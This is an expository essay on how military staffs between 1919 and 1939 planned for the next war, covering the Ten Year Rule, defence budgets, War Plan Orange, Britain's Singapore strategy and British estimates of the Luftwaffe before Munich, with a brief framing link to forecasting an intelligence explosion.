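# Military planning for future wars between 1919 and 1939, and how well it foresaw them

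## The situation of military planners between 1919 and 1939

Between the peace settlement of 1919 and the German invasion of Poland in September 1939, the staffs of armies, navies and air forces planned for the next large war without knowing when it would come, who would fight on which side, or how well the newer weapons would work. The war lasted until 1945 and tested nearly everything they had written. People who expect an intelligence explosion study these two decades because the planners also had to prepare, with little money, for an upheaval whose date and form they could not know. In an intelligence explosion, AI would speed up research, including AI research, so much that decades of progress would arrive in years.

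A war plan is a written scheme for fighting a named enemy. It sets out the planners' assumptions about how the war will start, their aims, the phases of the campaign, and the forces to be used. Doctrine is a force's agreed general approach to fighting, which its schools teach and its units practise before any war begins. An army can have good doctrine but a poor war plan, or the reverse. A general staff is the permanent body of officers that writes both. Its members study foreign armies and work out movements and supply in peacetime, so that a commander does not have to start from nothing when war breaks out. Prussia developed the model in the nineteenth century, and most other powers copied it in some form after Prussia's victory over France in 1871.

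### Who did the planning

In the United States the army and the navy answered to separate cabinet departments, and each had its own planners. The army's planners worked in the War Plans Division of the War Department General Staff. There were few of them, and the army made up part of the shortage with students at the Army War College. *Chasing Emergence* (Carter, 2019) describes how officers there drew up plans and played them through as war games every year as part of the course. Plans that needed both services went to the Joint Board, a committee of senior army and navy officers. Godin (2004) dates the board's creation to July 1903 and its reconstitution to 1919, after which it had six members and a Joint Planning Committee to do its drafting. The United States had no independent air force, and its military airmen belonged to the army or the navy.

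Britain had a separate air force, the Royal Air Force, and so had three services to reconcile. In 1923 the government considered putting all three under a single minister of defence but decided against it. Its statement to Parliament in Hansard (1923), the official record of debates, admitted that under the existing system only the Prime Minister, who had little time for it, was directly responsible for starting a consistent line of defence policy. Ministers chose instead to strengthen the Committee of Imperial Defence, an advisory body, and to have the professional heads of the three services advise it jointly as the Chiefs of Staff. From 1927 a Joint Planning Committee worked for the Chiefs. *Committee of Imperial Defence*, The National Archives' catalogue of the committee's papers, lists the planning committee's members as the three services' directors of plans, each of whom already had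 his own service's planning to run. They got three more officers in 1936.

France had separate staffs for the army, the navy and, from 1933, the air force. The army's senior generals sat on the Superior War Council, whose vice-president would take command in wartime. The Treaty of Versailles abolished Germany's general staff, but the army continued the staff's work in an office called the Truppenamt, or Troop Office, until Hitler's government openly restored the general staff in 1935. Japan had an army staff and a navy staff, each with direct access to the emperor and largely outside the cabinet's control. The army prepared mainly to fight the Soviet Union and the navy to fight the United States, and no official could order either to give way. The Soviet Union's Red Army Staff was renamed the General Staff in 1935. Two years later Stalin began killing the army's leaders, including Mikhail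 Tukhachevsky, who had headed the staff in the 1920s.

### Money, public opinion and the Ten Year Rule

On 15 August 1919 the British War Cabinet told the services to budget on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war during the next ten years, an instruction historians call the Ten Year Rule. When the Prime Minister restated it in February 1924, he said the services should still provide for expanding their trained units in an emergency (Hansard 1924). In 1928 Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, persuaded his colleagues to make the rule rolling, so that the ten years began again each day. The Cabinet cancelled the rule in March 1932, after Japan had attacked Manchuria and Shanghai.

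As a forecast, the 1919 version of the rule was correct, since no great war came before August 1929. The rolling version was correct until 3 September 1929, exactly ten years before Britain declared war on Germany. After that, the same wording was wrong every day until its cancellation two and a half years later. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, had objected in 1928 that no one could rule out war for ten years from any given day.

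Historians disagree about how much harm the rule did. Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, the British official history, lists it with hopeful assumptions about foreign policy and a lack of money among the reasons why the services had not completed their 1920s programmes by 1933. Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, judges that its effect was modest even in the 1920s. *Interwar*, a chapter on the British and Commonwealth armies, gives figures that can support either view. Army spending fell from £974 million in 1918/19 to £45.4 million in 1922/23 and reached a low of £35.9 million in 1932/33. But most of that fall came from the end of the world war, and total defence spending fell only from 2.9 to 2.7 per cent of national output between 1927/28 and 1930/31, although the rolling rule was in force for most of that period. Churchill also meant the rule to hold back mass production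 while leaving the services free to experiment. The Depression would probably have kept budgets low even without the rule.

Other countries were poor too, or felt poor. The American military historian Williamson Murray (2002), in *Two Lectures*, describes German soldiers on manoeuvres before 1933 using cars covered with plywood as tanks and motorcycles as aircraft. Spending then rose at very different rates. The table uses the yearly figures in *Interwar*. Because currencies were unstable and hard to convert, and prices also changed, the table is useful only for showing approximate growth within each row.

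| Country | Defence spending, 1933 | Defence spending, 1938 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (million Reichsmarks) | 750 | 17,247 | 23-fold |
| Japan (million yen) | 873 | 6,097 | 7-fold |
| Soviet Union (million roubles) | 4,299 | 23,200 | 5.4-fold |
| Britain (million pounds) | 107.6 | 397.4 | 3.7-fold |
| Italy (million lire) | 4,575 | 13,446 | 2.9-fold |
| France (million francs) | 13,431 | 29,153 | 2.2-fold |
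| United States (million dollars) | 648 | 1,030 | 1.6-fold |

The democracies' slowness came in large part from how their voters and most of their ministers felt about war. Gibbs argues that the British could justify the bloodshed of 1914–18 to themselves only as a war to end war. On that view there was no need to ask how another such war might start, and the British largely failed to examine what they would do in one. In November 1933 the government set up an inquiry into the state of the forces, but asked it only to find out what was still missing from the programmes of the 1920s, which dated from when Germany was disarmed. Ministers did not tell their advisers to plan for actual needs instead until July 1935. In the United States, according to Murray, many army officers expected Germany to try again to dominate Europe and to draw their country in, while most of their fellow citizens believed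 the country would never fight abroad again.

Britain at first rearmed mainly to support its diplomacy. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of the official history of British war production, describes the early programmes as a display, with a front line that looked impressive on paper but had few reserves behind it. The Treasury also wanted to protect an economy that was just recovering from the Depression, and the government did not shape its plans for a land war in Europe until the spring of 1939. Defence spending had already risen by then, from 2.8 per cent of national income in 1934–35 to 7.7 per cent in 1938–39, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*. The Americans started later still. Murray dates full rearmament to 1938 for the navy, September 1939 for the army's air arm and the summer of 1940 for the rest of the army. Until then American officers were planning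 for forces that did not exist, and Carter quotes the historian Henry Gole, who found something surreal in "a third-rate military thinking first-rate global schemes".

### The weapons of 1918

The planners could draw on a recent war in which most of the new weapons had already been used, in rough form. The submarine was the most developed. In April 1917 German boats sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping, and Britain might have run short of food if the navy had not begun to escort merchant ships in convoys. The tank was much cruder. The British heavy tank of 1918 moved at about a fast walking pace, and of the more than 400 that attacked at Amiens on 8 August, only a handful were still fit to fight a few days later. German bombers had raided London, and a British force based in eastern France had bombed German industrial towns, but neither campaign did enough damage to show what a larger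 one would do. In July 1918 seven fighters took off from the aircraft carrier HMS *Furious* and destroyed two German airships in their sheds at Tondern. The ship had no safe way to land the aircraft, so the pilots had to come down in the sea or in neutral Denmark.

From this, Murray argues more generally that by November 1918 soldiers and sailors had seen an early form of virtually every major change in fighting that matured in the Second World War: submarine war, strategic bombing (air attack on an enemy's cities and industry), aircraft carriers, and combined arms (the use of infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft together). His one exception is the landing of troops by parachute and glider, though an American had advocated even that before the First World War ended. He treats radar as a possible exception to the generally steady technical change of the period.

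Murray contrasts the interwar years with the period from 1871 to 1914. The Franco-Prussian War had been short and decisive, and so gave European armies a poor idea of the war to come. Four decades of peace among the great powers of western Europe followed, in which electricity, the telephone, the internal combustion engine and industrial chemistry changed civilian life as well as weapons. Officers noticed the new weapons, and their journals discussed them seriously, but few had any experience to check an argument against. Until about 1907, the German army's yearly manoeuvres ended with a cavalry charge that the Kaiser led in person. Most experts also believed that modern economies could not sustain a long war. The planners of the 1920s had an easier task in nearly every respect. They had been in combat themselves, most had a particular opponent in mind, and they had only twenty years in which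 to forget the last war. Murray thought the earlier period was the better guide to his own time.

The claim is largely right but too broad. The atomic bomb, which ended the war with Japan, had no early form in 1918. Several weapons of the First World War also turned out to have little future. Poison gas was in wide use by the end of that war, and governments spent heavily on masks against it, but the European armies hardly used it against one another in the Second. Airships had bombed London and scouted for fleets, and the US Navy went on building them into the 1930s. Its chief of aviation died when one of them, the *Akron*, crashed in 1933. Someone in 1918 could have listed the right weapons, but would have included wrong ones too, with no way to tell them apart. Nor could they have known from such a list how far a carrier's aircraft would reach, or how many bombers it would take to stop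 a factory. Murray acknowledges that the possibilities remained unclear to victors and vanquished alike.

### Three tests of a plan

A plan can be judged by whether the planners forecast correctly, whether the preparation was useful even if the forecast was wrong, and whether the planners did better than a rival or than they would have done with no plan. A plan often does well by one of these tests and badly by another.

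In an invented example, the military staff of an island state predicts in 1925 that the country to the north will land troops at the main harbour within ten years. The government buys heavy guns to cover the harbour and builds a coastal road to supply them. In 1938 a different country lands in the south, so the forecast was wrong about the enemy, the place and the date. The guns are useless, but the road lets the garrison reach the south in a day instead of a week, and the island holds out for two months until an ally arrives. A neighbouring island of the same size, with no road, falls to the same invader in four days. The plan was therefore wrong as a forecast, partly useful in the war, and good when judged against the neighbour's result.

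Of the three, forecasting is the easiest to check, because planners wrote their assumptions down. According to Gibbs, British planners foresaw the first months of the war in north-western Europe fairly well, and some of the later fighting in North Africa. They did not foresee the German conquest of western Europe and most of western Russia, or the Japanese advance across South-east Asia and the Pacific, which together made up most of the war up to 1942. Whether their work was wasted depends on what the forces they had built could do in the war that actually came.

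Murray argues for judging military planners against their opponents. Military leaders will always get part of the problem wrong, he says, so what counts is to get it "less wrong" than the opponent and then adapt faster. This standard seems fair to people who had to act on poor information, but the verdict can depend on the date chosen. In June 1940 the German army's preparations were plainly better than the French army's. By 1943 Germany was fighting from the Atlantic to the Russian plains without the supply system or intelligence service for it because, as Murray stresses, its officers had prepared for a war in central Europe. Comparing a plan with no plan at all is harder still, since we can't observe what would have happened without one. One substitute is to look at the same country's earlier wars. Carter compares American mobilization in the Second World War with the muddles of 1898 and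 1917 and credits planning for much of the improvement, though the country was also a good deal richer by then.

### Hindsight and missing failures

Everyone who applies these tests today knows how the war ended, and that knowledge distorts judgement through hindsight bias, which psychologists have measured. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave readers a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those readers rated the outcome they had been told as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Murray describes the same bias in historians, who start from the German breakthrough on the Meuse in 1940, or the Battle of Midway, and work back to the decisions that led there, leaving out the arguments and accidents that might have led somewhere else. An officer who doubted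 the tank in 1925 looks foolish now, but he had seen the tanks of 1918 break down.

People also remember some cases more than others. Staffs between the wars wrote many plans for wars that never took place, and inventors and officers promoted many ideas that came to nothing. Historians have written little about most of these, but a great deal about the carrier and the panzer division. According to Murray, German generals also spread a version of events after 1945 that excused their own part in the catastrophe, and it long helped to shape what historians thought of the German army.

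Murray notes that virtually every distinguished American admiral of the Second World War had graduated from the Naval War College, and he takes this as a sign of what the college achieved. He may be right, but attendance helped an officer's career, so the undistinguished admirals had probably graduated from it too. Without counting them, we can't tell much from the figure about whether the teaching made a difference. Murray points out in the same lectures that the French army also took its war college very seriously, and that army was defeated in 1940.

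## Choosing an enemy and writing a war plan for the Pacific

War Plan Orange, the American plan for a war with Japan, is probably the interwar plan that historians praise most. Army and Navy officers worked on it, with interruptions, from 1906 to 1938, and the war of 1941 to 1945 followed its broad outline. It also committed American forces to defending the Philippines, which many of the officers involved thought impossible.

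### Why the planners chose Japan

The United States took the Philippines and Guam from Spain in 1898. Manila was about 7,000 miles from California but less than 1,500 miles from Japan's southernmost naval bases. In April 1904 the Army's Chief of Staff, Adna Chaffee, suggested that the Joint Board prepare plans for emergencies that would need both the Army and the Navy. According to *The Beginnings of Pacific Strategy*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the Second World War, this proposal led to the color plans, each of which dealt with one country. Black was Germany, Red was Britain, Green was Mexico and Orange was Japan.

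At first, Germany worried American planners most. *Joint U.S. Army-Navy War Planning on the Eve of the First World War* (Carlson, 1998) says that Japan became the chief opponent in the Naval War College's plans and games in 1906, the year after it defeated Russia. A war scare in the summer of 1907, after San Francisco's school board segregated Japanese pupils, led to the first serious study of how to meet a Japanese attack.

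After the First World War, American planners considered which countries could fight the United States and which might want to. Only Britain was strong enough to have much hope of winning, but it was exhausted and had no wish to fight. Japan had several unsettled quarrels with the United States. It had also gained Germany's islands in the central Pacific (the Marshalls, the Carolines and all the Marianas except Guam), which lay across the route from Hawaii to Manila. In December 1921 the Army's planners named Japan the most probable enemy, reasoning that its expansion was bound to collide eventually with American policy in the region. They also studied a war against Britain and Japan together, though they noted in their drafts that it was unlikely.

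American planners correctly identified Japan as the enemy but were less sure what would start the war. In 1933 the Army's planners in Washington argued that Japan would not attack in the near future because it depended too heavily on trade with the United States. They thought only armed American intervention in Asia would give Japan a reason to attack. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japan's dependence on American trade helped persuade its leaders to fight before their stocks ran out.

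### Two ways across the ocean

By 1912 the planners expected a war in three phases. Japan would first overrun the American possessions in the western Pacific, which were too close to Japan and too weakly held to save. The US fleet would then fight its way back across the ocean. Finally, it would cut off Japan's imports and bombard the country until the government gave in. Japan had to bring in much of its fuel and raw materials by sea, so the planners hoped to win without invading. The 1924 plan allowed "such further action as may be required to win the war" if the blockade failed.

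Most of the argument was about the second phase. Edward Miller, whose *War Plan Orange* (1991) is the standard history, calls the two camps thrusters and cautionaries. The thrusters wanted the fleet to sail for Manila as soon as it could assemble. Manila Bay was the only harbor west of Hawaii large enough to serve as its base, and if the garrison could hold out until the ships arrived, the Navy would not have to win the harbor back. The cautionaries wanted to advance by taking islands on the way and building a base on each. Rear Admiral Raymond Rodgers had outlined an advance of this kind in 1911, when the Marshalls and Carolines were still German.

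The timetable worked against the thrusters. According to Carlson, planners estimated before the First World War that the American fleet would need 68 days to reach the Philippines, or more than 100 if the enemy closed the Panama Canal, while a Japanese fleet would need eight. The first postwar plan nevertheless followed the thrusters' approach. The version that the service secretaries approved in 1924 called for 50,000 soldiers, more than a third of the Army, to sail from the west coast when war broke out. The forces already in the Philippines numbered no more than 15,000 men, and the naval yards there could make only minor repairs. *The Beginnings of Pacific Strategy* calls the plan more a statement of hopes than a realistic appraisal.

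The planners gradually moved away from sending reinforcements straight to Manila. In 1926 they accepted that the fleet would first need bases in the Japanese-held islands. Some of them then proposed keeping most of the fleet east of Hawaii and wearing Japan down through economic pressure and raids on its trade. The Joint Board rejected this in January 1928 and ordered an offensive plan, which the secretaries approved that summer. The new plan allowed more time to gather troops and put more emphasis on protecting the supply route. In the 1935 revision, the Navy's planners set out an advance in steps, first to the Marshalls and then to the Carolines. The first troops would leave the west coast twelve days after mobilization.

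The difficulty of repairing ships was the strongest argument for going slowly. In a 1922 treaty the United States had promised not to add to the fortifications on its islands west of Hawaii, so a battleship torpedoed in the western Pacific would have to go back some 5,000 miles to Pearl Harbor, while a damaged Japanese ship could be home in days. In the early 1930s the United States had fifteen capital ships and Japan had nine. If the Americans left three behind to guard other waters and torpedoes disabled three more on the voyage, the two fleets would be equal in number, but the Americans would be short of fuel and far from a dock. The Naval War College's *Operations Problem IV-1933* (1933), an analysis of a game that tried a non-stop voyage, came to a similar conclusion about the fleet's condition on arrival. Friedman's *Winning a Future War* (2018) credits such games with shaping the plan's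 final form. But the planners had begun to move toward an island advance seven years before the 1933 game, so it probably settled an argument the thrusters were already losing.

### The promise to defend the Philippines

A slower advance would leave the soldiers in the Philippines waiting longer for the fleet. As early as 1919, Captain Harry Yarnell, a Navy planner, wrote that Japan seemed certain to capture the islands eventually. In July 1922 his colleagues reported that Japan could take both the Philippines and Guam before the fleet arrived, and that the garrison could only hold on and make the conquest difficult.

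Leonard Wood, the Governor-General of the Philippines and a former Army Chief of Staff, protested to the Secretary of War. He argued that abandoning American soldiers and citizens, and then fighting a long war to get the islands back, would ruin the country's standing abroad and demoralize its people. He did not explain how the fleet could get there in time, but he wanted the planners ordered to keep working until they found a way. Whether or not Wood's letter was the cause, the next estimate left out any mention of giving up the islands. Under the 1924 plan, the garrison was to hold Manila Bay until the fleet came.

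The Army's own figures made this look hopeless. In 1928 its planners estimated that Japan could have 50,000 to 60,000 men off Luzon, the main island, within a week and land 300,000 within a month. To meet them the Army had 11,000 soldiers in the Philippines, 7,000 of them Filipinos, with about 6,000 local police, nine bombers and eleven fighters.

In 1933 Brigadier General Stanley Embick, who commanded the fortified island of Corregidor at the mouth of Manila Bay, wrote that carrying out the plan would be "literally an act of madness". He thought Corregidor could perhaps hold out for a year and keep Japanese ships out of the bay. But Japanese troops could come overland and occupy the shore around the bay, which would prevent the American fleet from using it too. The fleet would therefore have to capture and build other bases on its way, which would take two or three years, longer than the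 garrison could last. Embick wanted the United States to seek an agreement making the Philippines neutral, bring its troops home and defend a line from Alaska through Hawaii to Panama. The general commanding the whole Philippine garrison agreed. A year later, after Congress had promised the islands independence by 1946, the senior Army and Navy commanders in the area jointly told Washington that they could not carry out their missions. The Joint Board answered that reinforcements would come as planned.

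Embick went on to head the War Plans Division and made the same case there, with some success. In 1936 the planners cut the garrison's task to holding the entrance to the bay, and the Army's part of the plan no longer provided for any reinforcements. Before the First World War the planners had spoken of relief in three or four months. By 1936 they estimated two to three years, and the joint plan of 1938 gave no estimate.

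The mission stayed in the plan even though the Secretaries of War and the Navy warned the Secretary of State in the autumn of 1935 that the country might have to fight Japan under conditions that ruled out success. Only the President and Congress could give up the Philippines, and they would neither do that nor pay to defend them. Many planners also thought the islands too valuable to leave. In 1934 the joint planners argued that withdrawal would let Japan act unopposed in the western Pacific. The Navy had another reason to resist Embick, because a fleet kept behind the Alaska–Panama line would have had little role beyond patrolling it.

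By the end of 1937 the Army and Navy could not agree on a plan, so the Joint Board gave the job to Embick and Rear Admiral James Richardson. They produced a text in a month by removing what each service disliked in the other's proposals. The Army dropped its demand that the President approve any operation west of Hawaii, and the Navy dropped its references to destroying the Japanese fleet and to an early move into the western Pacific. Morton (1959), in *War Plan ORANGE*, shows that both secretaries had approved the plan by 28 February 1938, a week after its date.

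In *Scylla and Charybdis*, a study of the Army's share in the plan, Cannon (2012) objects to Miller's picture of a sensible Navy held back by Army wishful thinking. Cannon judges the 1924 plan impractical and the 1928 plan only slightly better, and argues that either would have led to an early defeat, but considers the 1938 plan within the Army's means. That seems right, though partly because the 1938 plan required so much less of the Army.

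In the summer of 1941 the War Department changed its policy and tried to make the whole archipelago defensible. It put Douglas MacArthur in command and began to send heavy bombers. MacArthur planned to stop an invasion on the beaches. When the main Japanese landings broke through in late December, he returned to the older plan and withdrew to the Bataan peninsula, on the north side of Manila Bay. Much of the food needed for that plan was in depots farther forward, which his troops had to abandon, and they were on half rations from early January. Bataan surrendered on 9 April 1942 and Corregidor on 6 May. The defenders had kept Japan from using the harbor for five months, but Japan conquered the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies in the meantime.

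### The plan compared with the war

The table sets the plans, mostly in their versions of the 1930s, beside what happened.

| Subject | In the plans | In the war |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Surprise attack with no declaration of war | Carrier aircraft struck the fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 |
| Philippines | Garrison holds the mouth of Manila Bay, with no date for relief | Last major position fell after five months; Americans landed again in October 1944 |
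| Island advance | Marshalls, Carolines, then farther west | Gilberts, Marshalls, Marianas, Philippines; US forces bypassed much of the Carolines |
| Lines of advance | One, across the central Pacific | Two, across the central Pacific and along New Guinea |
| Fleet battle | One decisive battle between battleship fleets | Several large battles, mostly between aircraft and ships |
| Blockade | Last phase, after the fleet controls the sea | From the first day, by submarine; nearly complete by mid-1945 |
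| Submarines | Scouts first, then a share in the blockade | Sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost |
| Duration | Two to three years to reach the Philippines in force | Almost three years to reach them; three years and eight months in all |
| End | Surrender under blockade and bombardment | Surrender after blockade, firebombing, two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack |

Miller treats Orange as a sound strategy that the country carried out in most essentials. The rows on the island advance and the duration support him, as does the expectation that Japan would strike first and take the western Pacific. These parts of the plan rested mainly on distance, the position of the islands and Japan's need for imports, which changed little between 1911 and 1941. Only a few routes from Hawaii to Japan were practical, so a capable staff that started from nothing in 1942 might have settled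 on a similar one. But it would have lacked the officers, ships and techniques that thirty years of work on the problem had produced.

The critics say that the planners failed to foresee what aircraft carriers and submarines would do. Hoffman argues in *America Adapting* that the Navy built and trained its fleet for the plan and then found it poorly suited to the war that began in 1941. The clearest case is the battle between lines of battleships, which took place once, at night in the Surigao Strait in October 1944. By then carriers had decided the main battles, and five of the six American battleships present had been sunk or damaged at Pearl Harbor.

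The planners foresaw the attack on Pearl Harbor. They had assumed a surprise opening in every Orange plan since the Russo-Japanese War, and in 1936 they wrote that the defense of Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, would depend "almost wholly upon our not being totally surprised by the enemy". The warning did not help the fleet because it did not lead to an adequate watch on the morning of the attack.

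The two lines of advance came from an unresolved question of command. In 1924 the planners had proposed a single commander for all Army and Navy forces in the Pacific. The Joint Board struck out the proposal, and did so again after the planners argued for it a second time. In 1942 neither service would put its main forces under the other, so Admiral Chester Nimitz received command of most of the ocean and MacArthur command of the southwest, and each led his own offensive. Historians still argue about whether the two offensives kept the Japanese off balance or wasted ships and men.

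No one drafting Orange could have included the atomic bomb, since physicists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938. But the bomb makes it hard to judge the plan's main claim, that blockade and bombardment could defeat Japan without an invasion. By August 1945 the blockade had nearly stopped Japan's imports, but the Americans doubted that it would be enough and were preparing to invade in November. The atomic bombs and the Soviet attack came first, so we can't tell how long Japan would have held out without them.

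### The submarine campaign

Orange contributed less to the submarines' success than the table might suggest. The plan had them scout ahead of the battleships and join the blockade only near the end. The planners knew from 1917 what submarines could do to merchant shipping, but they had learned from the naval writer Alfred Thayer Mahan that fleets win wars by destroying other fleets. International law also forbade submarines to sink merchant ships without warning. Friedman suggests that the planners also gave submarines a limited role because they pictured a war in which Britain was a powerful neutral with large interests in Asia, and expected its presence to affect how the United States could fight.

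By 1941 the Navy's leaders had begun to think about attacking Japan's shipping, and a few hours after the raid on Pearl Harbor they ordered unrestricted submarine warfare. They had not prepared for such a campaign. Hoffman counts 51 American submarines in the Pacific then. Their captains had learned to aim by sound and to stay deep, in the belief that aircraft would easily spot them. They had not practiced the night surface attacks that the Germans used. Their torpedoes ran at least eleven feet deeper than set, so they could pass beneath the target. The Navy had trained a generation of crews who had never heard a live torpedo explode, and it did not establish the depth fault until a test off Australia in June 1942. Headquarters reprimanded the submarine *Gudgeon* for excessive caution on an early patrol, although its captain had followed the doctrine that headquarters had taught. The Navy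 removed more than 30 percent of its submarine captains in 1942.

The boats were well suited to this work. The Navy had wanted submarines that could cross the Pacific with the fleet, and the range and equipment this required also let them hunt merchant ships off Japan for weeks. By the end of the war the Navy had 252 submarines. The planners had forecast the wrong use for a very valuable weapon, and submariners spent more than a year of the war learning what they could have learned by firing a few live torpedoes in peacetime.

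### Britain's plan for Singapore

In October 1940 the U.S. Navy's planners let a British captain, A. W. Clarke, read their plans for war with Japan. Clarke was astonished at how detailed they were, according to *The U.S. Navy and War Plan Orange, 1933-1940*. Britain had been planning for war with Japan for almost as long as the United States had, and its plan was similar. The main British fleet would sail from European waters to Singapore, relieve or recapture Hong Kong, and then cut off Japan's trade.

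Britain could not afford one fleet for Europe and another for Asia. In 1921 the government decided instead to build a base at Singapore, with docks for the largest ships, and to send the fleet there when needed. Work stopped and started as governments changed, and the base opened only in 1938. The garrison would have to hold the base alone until the fleet arrived, which planners first estimated would take 42 days. They raised the estimate to 70 days in the late 1930s, to 90 in the summer of 1939 and to 180 that September, because Germany and Italy might now force Britain to keep its ships in Europe.

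Because the troops at Singapore now had to hold out for six months rather than six weeks, they could no longer concentrate on the island and its guns. They had to keep Japanese aircraft at a distance, which meant holding most of the Malay peninsula and its airfields. In August 1940 the Chiefs of Staff estimated that this would take 336 modern aircraft. When Japan attacked there were about 160, many of them obsolete. By then France had fallen and its navy was out of the war, so Britain needed its fleet in the Mediterranean as well as the Atlantic. London had already told Australia and New Zealand that it probably could not send adequate help.

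The British and the Americans made the same mistake with their garrisons. Both kept promising relief but set later dates for it. But the Americans also rewrote the rest of their plan until it no longer depended on Manila, and they could lose the first phase and keep fighting because they still had Hawaii, the west coast and the world's largest industry. The British had no similar plan for a war in which Singapore fell and the fleet stayed at home. With fewer ships and three possible enemies, they might not have been able to make one work.

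In the end Britain sent the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse*, with four destroyers and no aircraft carrier. Japanese aircraft sank both big ships on 10 December 1941. Singapore surrendered on 15 February 1942, ten weeks after the first landings in Malaya. The garrison had held out longer than the 42 days originally estimated, but Britain never sent the main fleet.

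## Estimating the strength of rivals

Admiral Tom Phillips, who commanded *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* on their last voyage, believed the ships were beyond the reach of Japanese torpedo aircraft. Many British and American officers would have agreed. They knew how heavily Japan depended on imported oil and steel, but had a poor idea of how far its aircraft could fly or how good its pilots were.

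### Where the estimates came from

Much of what staffs knew about foreign forces came from attachés, officers who worked openly at their country's embassies. Attachés in Tokyo could gather information easily in the 1920s. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke, 2016) describes how the Japanese Navy Ministry fully answered the American attaché's letters about its aircraft and air stations. It once replied that the number of reservists in its air service was "difficult to express" in figures, but an officer later explained that there were none. American visitors also toured the aircraft factories and questioned the designers. But the US Army never sent an airman to Tokyo, so infantry and artillery officers reported on Japan's air forces.

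Intercepted messages were another source of intelligence. In the 1920s a joint bureau of the War and State Departments, known as the Black Chamber, read Japan's secret diplomatic messages. The Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, closed it in 1929 because he thought the practice unethical, but the Army and Navy kept breaking codes themselves. Both services had few people for intelligence work. *Realistic Caution and Ambivalent Optimism*, an article by the historian Douglas Ford, records that the Army's intelligence division shrank from 282 officers at the end of the First World War to 44 in 1922. The two services did not always share what they found.

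Published budgets were useful only when governments reported them honestly. Germany was building an air force that the Treaty of Versailles forbade, so the British relied more on conversation and informants. *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939* (Purves, 1966) describes a German official who said in June 1933 that it was useless to keep the rearmament secret. Sir Robert Vansittart, the permanent head of the Foreign Office, had a private source inside the German Air Ministry.

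When staffs lacked information about a rival, they often asked what they would do in its position. This is sometimes the only method available, but it can lead planners to assume that the rival will reason and act as they would, which is called mirror imaging. *Italy Through the Looking Glass*, a thesis on British policy from 1939 to 1941, describes analysts who looked at Italy "but saw Britain".

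Even counting aircraft was difficult, because the total depended on the definition used. The British measured air forces by first-line strength, meaning the aircraft in fighting squadrons, excluding reserves and trainers. They first credited each German squadron with twelve aircraft and later with nine, and this change alone cut their figure for the same 114 squadrons from 1,368 aircraft to 1,026. In 1934 the Air Ministry thought about 250 German civil aircraft could serve in war, while Lord Rothermere's newspapers said 2,400. Historians' totals still vary with the definition. The Luftwaffe had 4,131 aircraft in September 1939, according to HyperWar Foundation's *First-line Aircraft*, but 552 of these were transports. *German Air Strength 1933 to 1939* (Overy, 1984) counts only serviceable combat aircraft and gets 2,893.

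Counting an enemy's forces does not show their skill, doctrine or intentions. A staff can know roughly how many divisions an enemy has and still misjudge where they will attack, as the French did in 1940.

### British estimates of the Luftwaffe

In *The Ultimate Enemy* (2010, first published 1985), Wark finds four phases in British intelligence on Germany. Until 1935, German secrecy hid a good deal, and the British underestimated Germany. For about the next year and a half, Germany was more open and the British were less worried. From the autumn of 1936 to the autumn of 1938, they exaggerated German strength. In the last year of peace, they decided, largely as a matter of faith, that they would win a war.

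*Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the British official history of home defence, reports that in 1934 the Air Ministry learned of a German plan for 576 first-line aircraft by October 1935, and then of a second stage that would bring the total to 1,368 a year later. In November Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that the Luftwaffe was already approaching equality with the Royal Air Force and would be almost twice its size by 1937. Stanley Baldwin, replying for the government, put the German total at 600 to 1,000 military aircraft of all types. At the end of the year the Germans had 565 aircraft of front-line types, many without engines or other parts, and their squadrons held 146.

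In the spring of 1935 Hitler told two visiting British ministers that the Luftwaffe had already caught up with the RAF. Air Ministry intelligence correctly judged that it had not, but Churchill's speeches and Baldwin's muddled replies had weakened the government's trust in its own sources. Hitler's boast may have helped him diplomatically, but it also led ministers to approve a larger British air programme soon afterwards.

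The table compares three British estimates with German records. The 1938 estimate is approximate. According to *The Eve of the War*, a later chapter of the same history, the new British programme would provide 1,352 bombers by 1940, only about as many as Germany was expected to have within months.

| Date of estimate | British estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|
| November 1934 | 600 to 1,000 military aircraft | 565 of front-line types at the end of the year |
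| Autumn 1936 | At least 4,000 first-line aircraft eventually | 3,579 combat aircraft in September 1939 |
| Spring 1938 | About 1,350 bombers within months | 1,128 bombers and 226 dive-bombers in September 1938 |

These are good estimates for a secretive opponent. Purves, who wrote before most government files were open, concluded that official figures were usually closer to the truth than those of the press or of private members of Parliament. Wark argues that the British exaggerated the Luftwaffe before Munich. If so, they seem to have overestimated what its aircraft could do more than how many it had.

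The British feared a "knock-out blow", a bombing attack on London at the very start of a war. The official history says this fear owed more to speculation than to evidence of German plans. The Royal Air Force's leaders believed that bombers would decide the next war and expected German airmen to think the same, as some did. *The Luftwaffe*, a history of the German air force, describes a 1933 proposal by Robert Knauss, an airline official, for 400 four-engined bombers to deter Poland and France. But German industry could barely produce 1,000 aircraft in its first programme, and most of those were trainers. Germany also had to expect fighting on its land frontiers from the first day, so Walther Wever, the Luftwaffe's first chief of staff, planned a force that could support the army and navy as well as bomb factories. The British were right about the ambitions of some German airmen, but gave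 too little weight to the limits that industry and geography placed on them.

### The effect at Munich

In September 1938 Hitler threatened to attack Czechoslovakia, and at Munich Britain and France agreed to let Germany take Czechoslovakia's border regions. The Luftwaffe then had 1,040 serviceable bombers but only 744 fully trained bomber crews. Murray (2014) puts its readiness that summer at barely over 50 per cent, whereas the German return for 26 September shows more than 90 per cent of combat aircraft serviceable. Both figures may be right, since squadrons usually make more aircraft serviceable when they expect a war. The bombers were also based in Germany, far from the Channel, and a staff officer in the Luftwaffe's Second Air Force thought they could do only minor damage to Britain.

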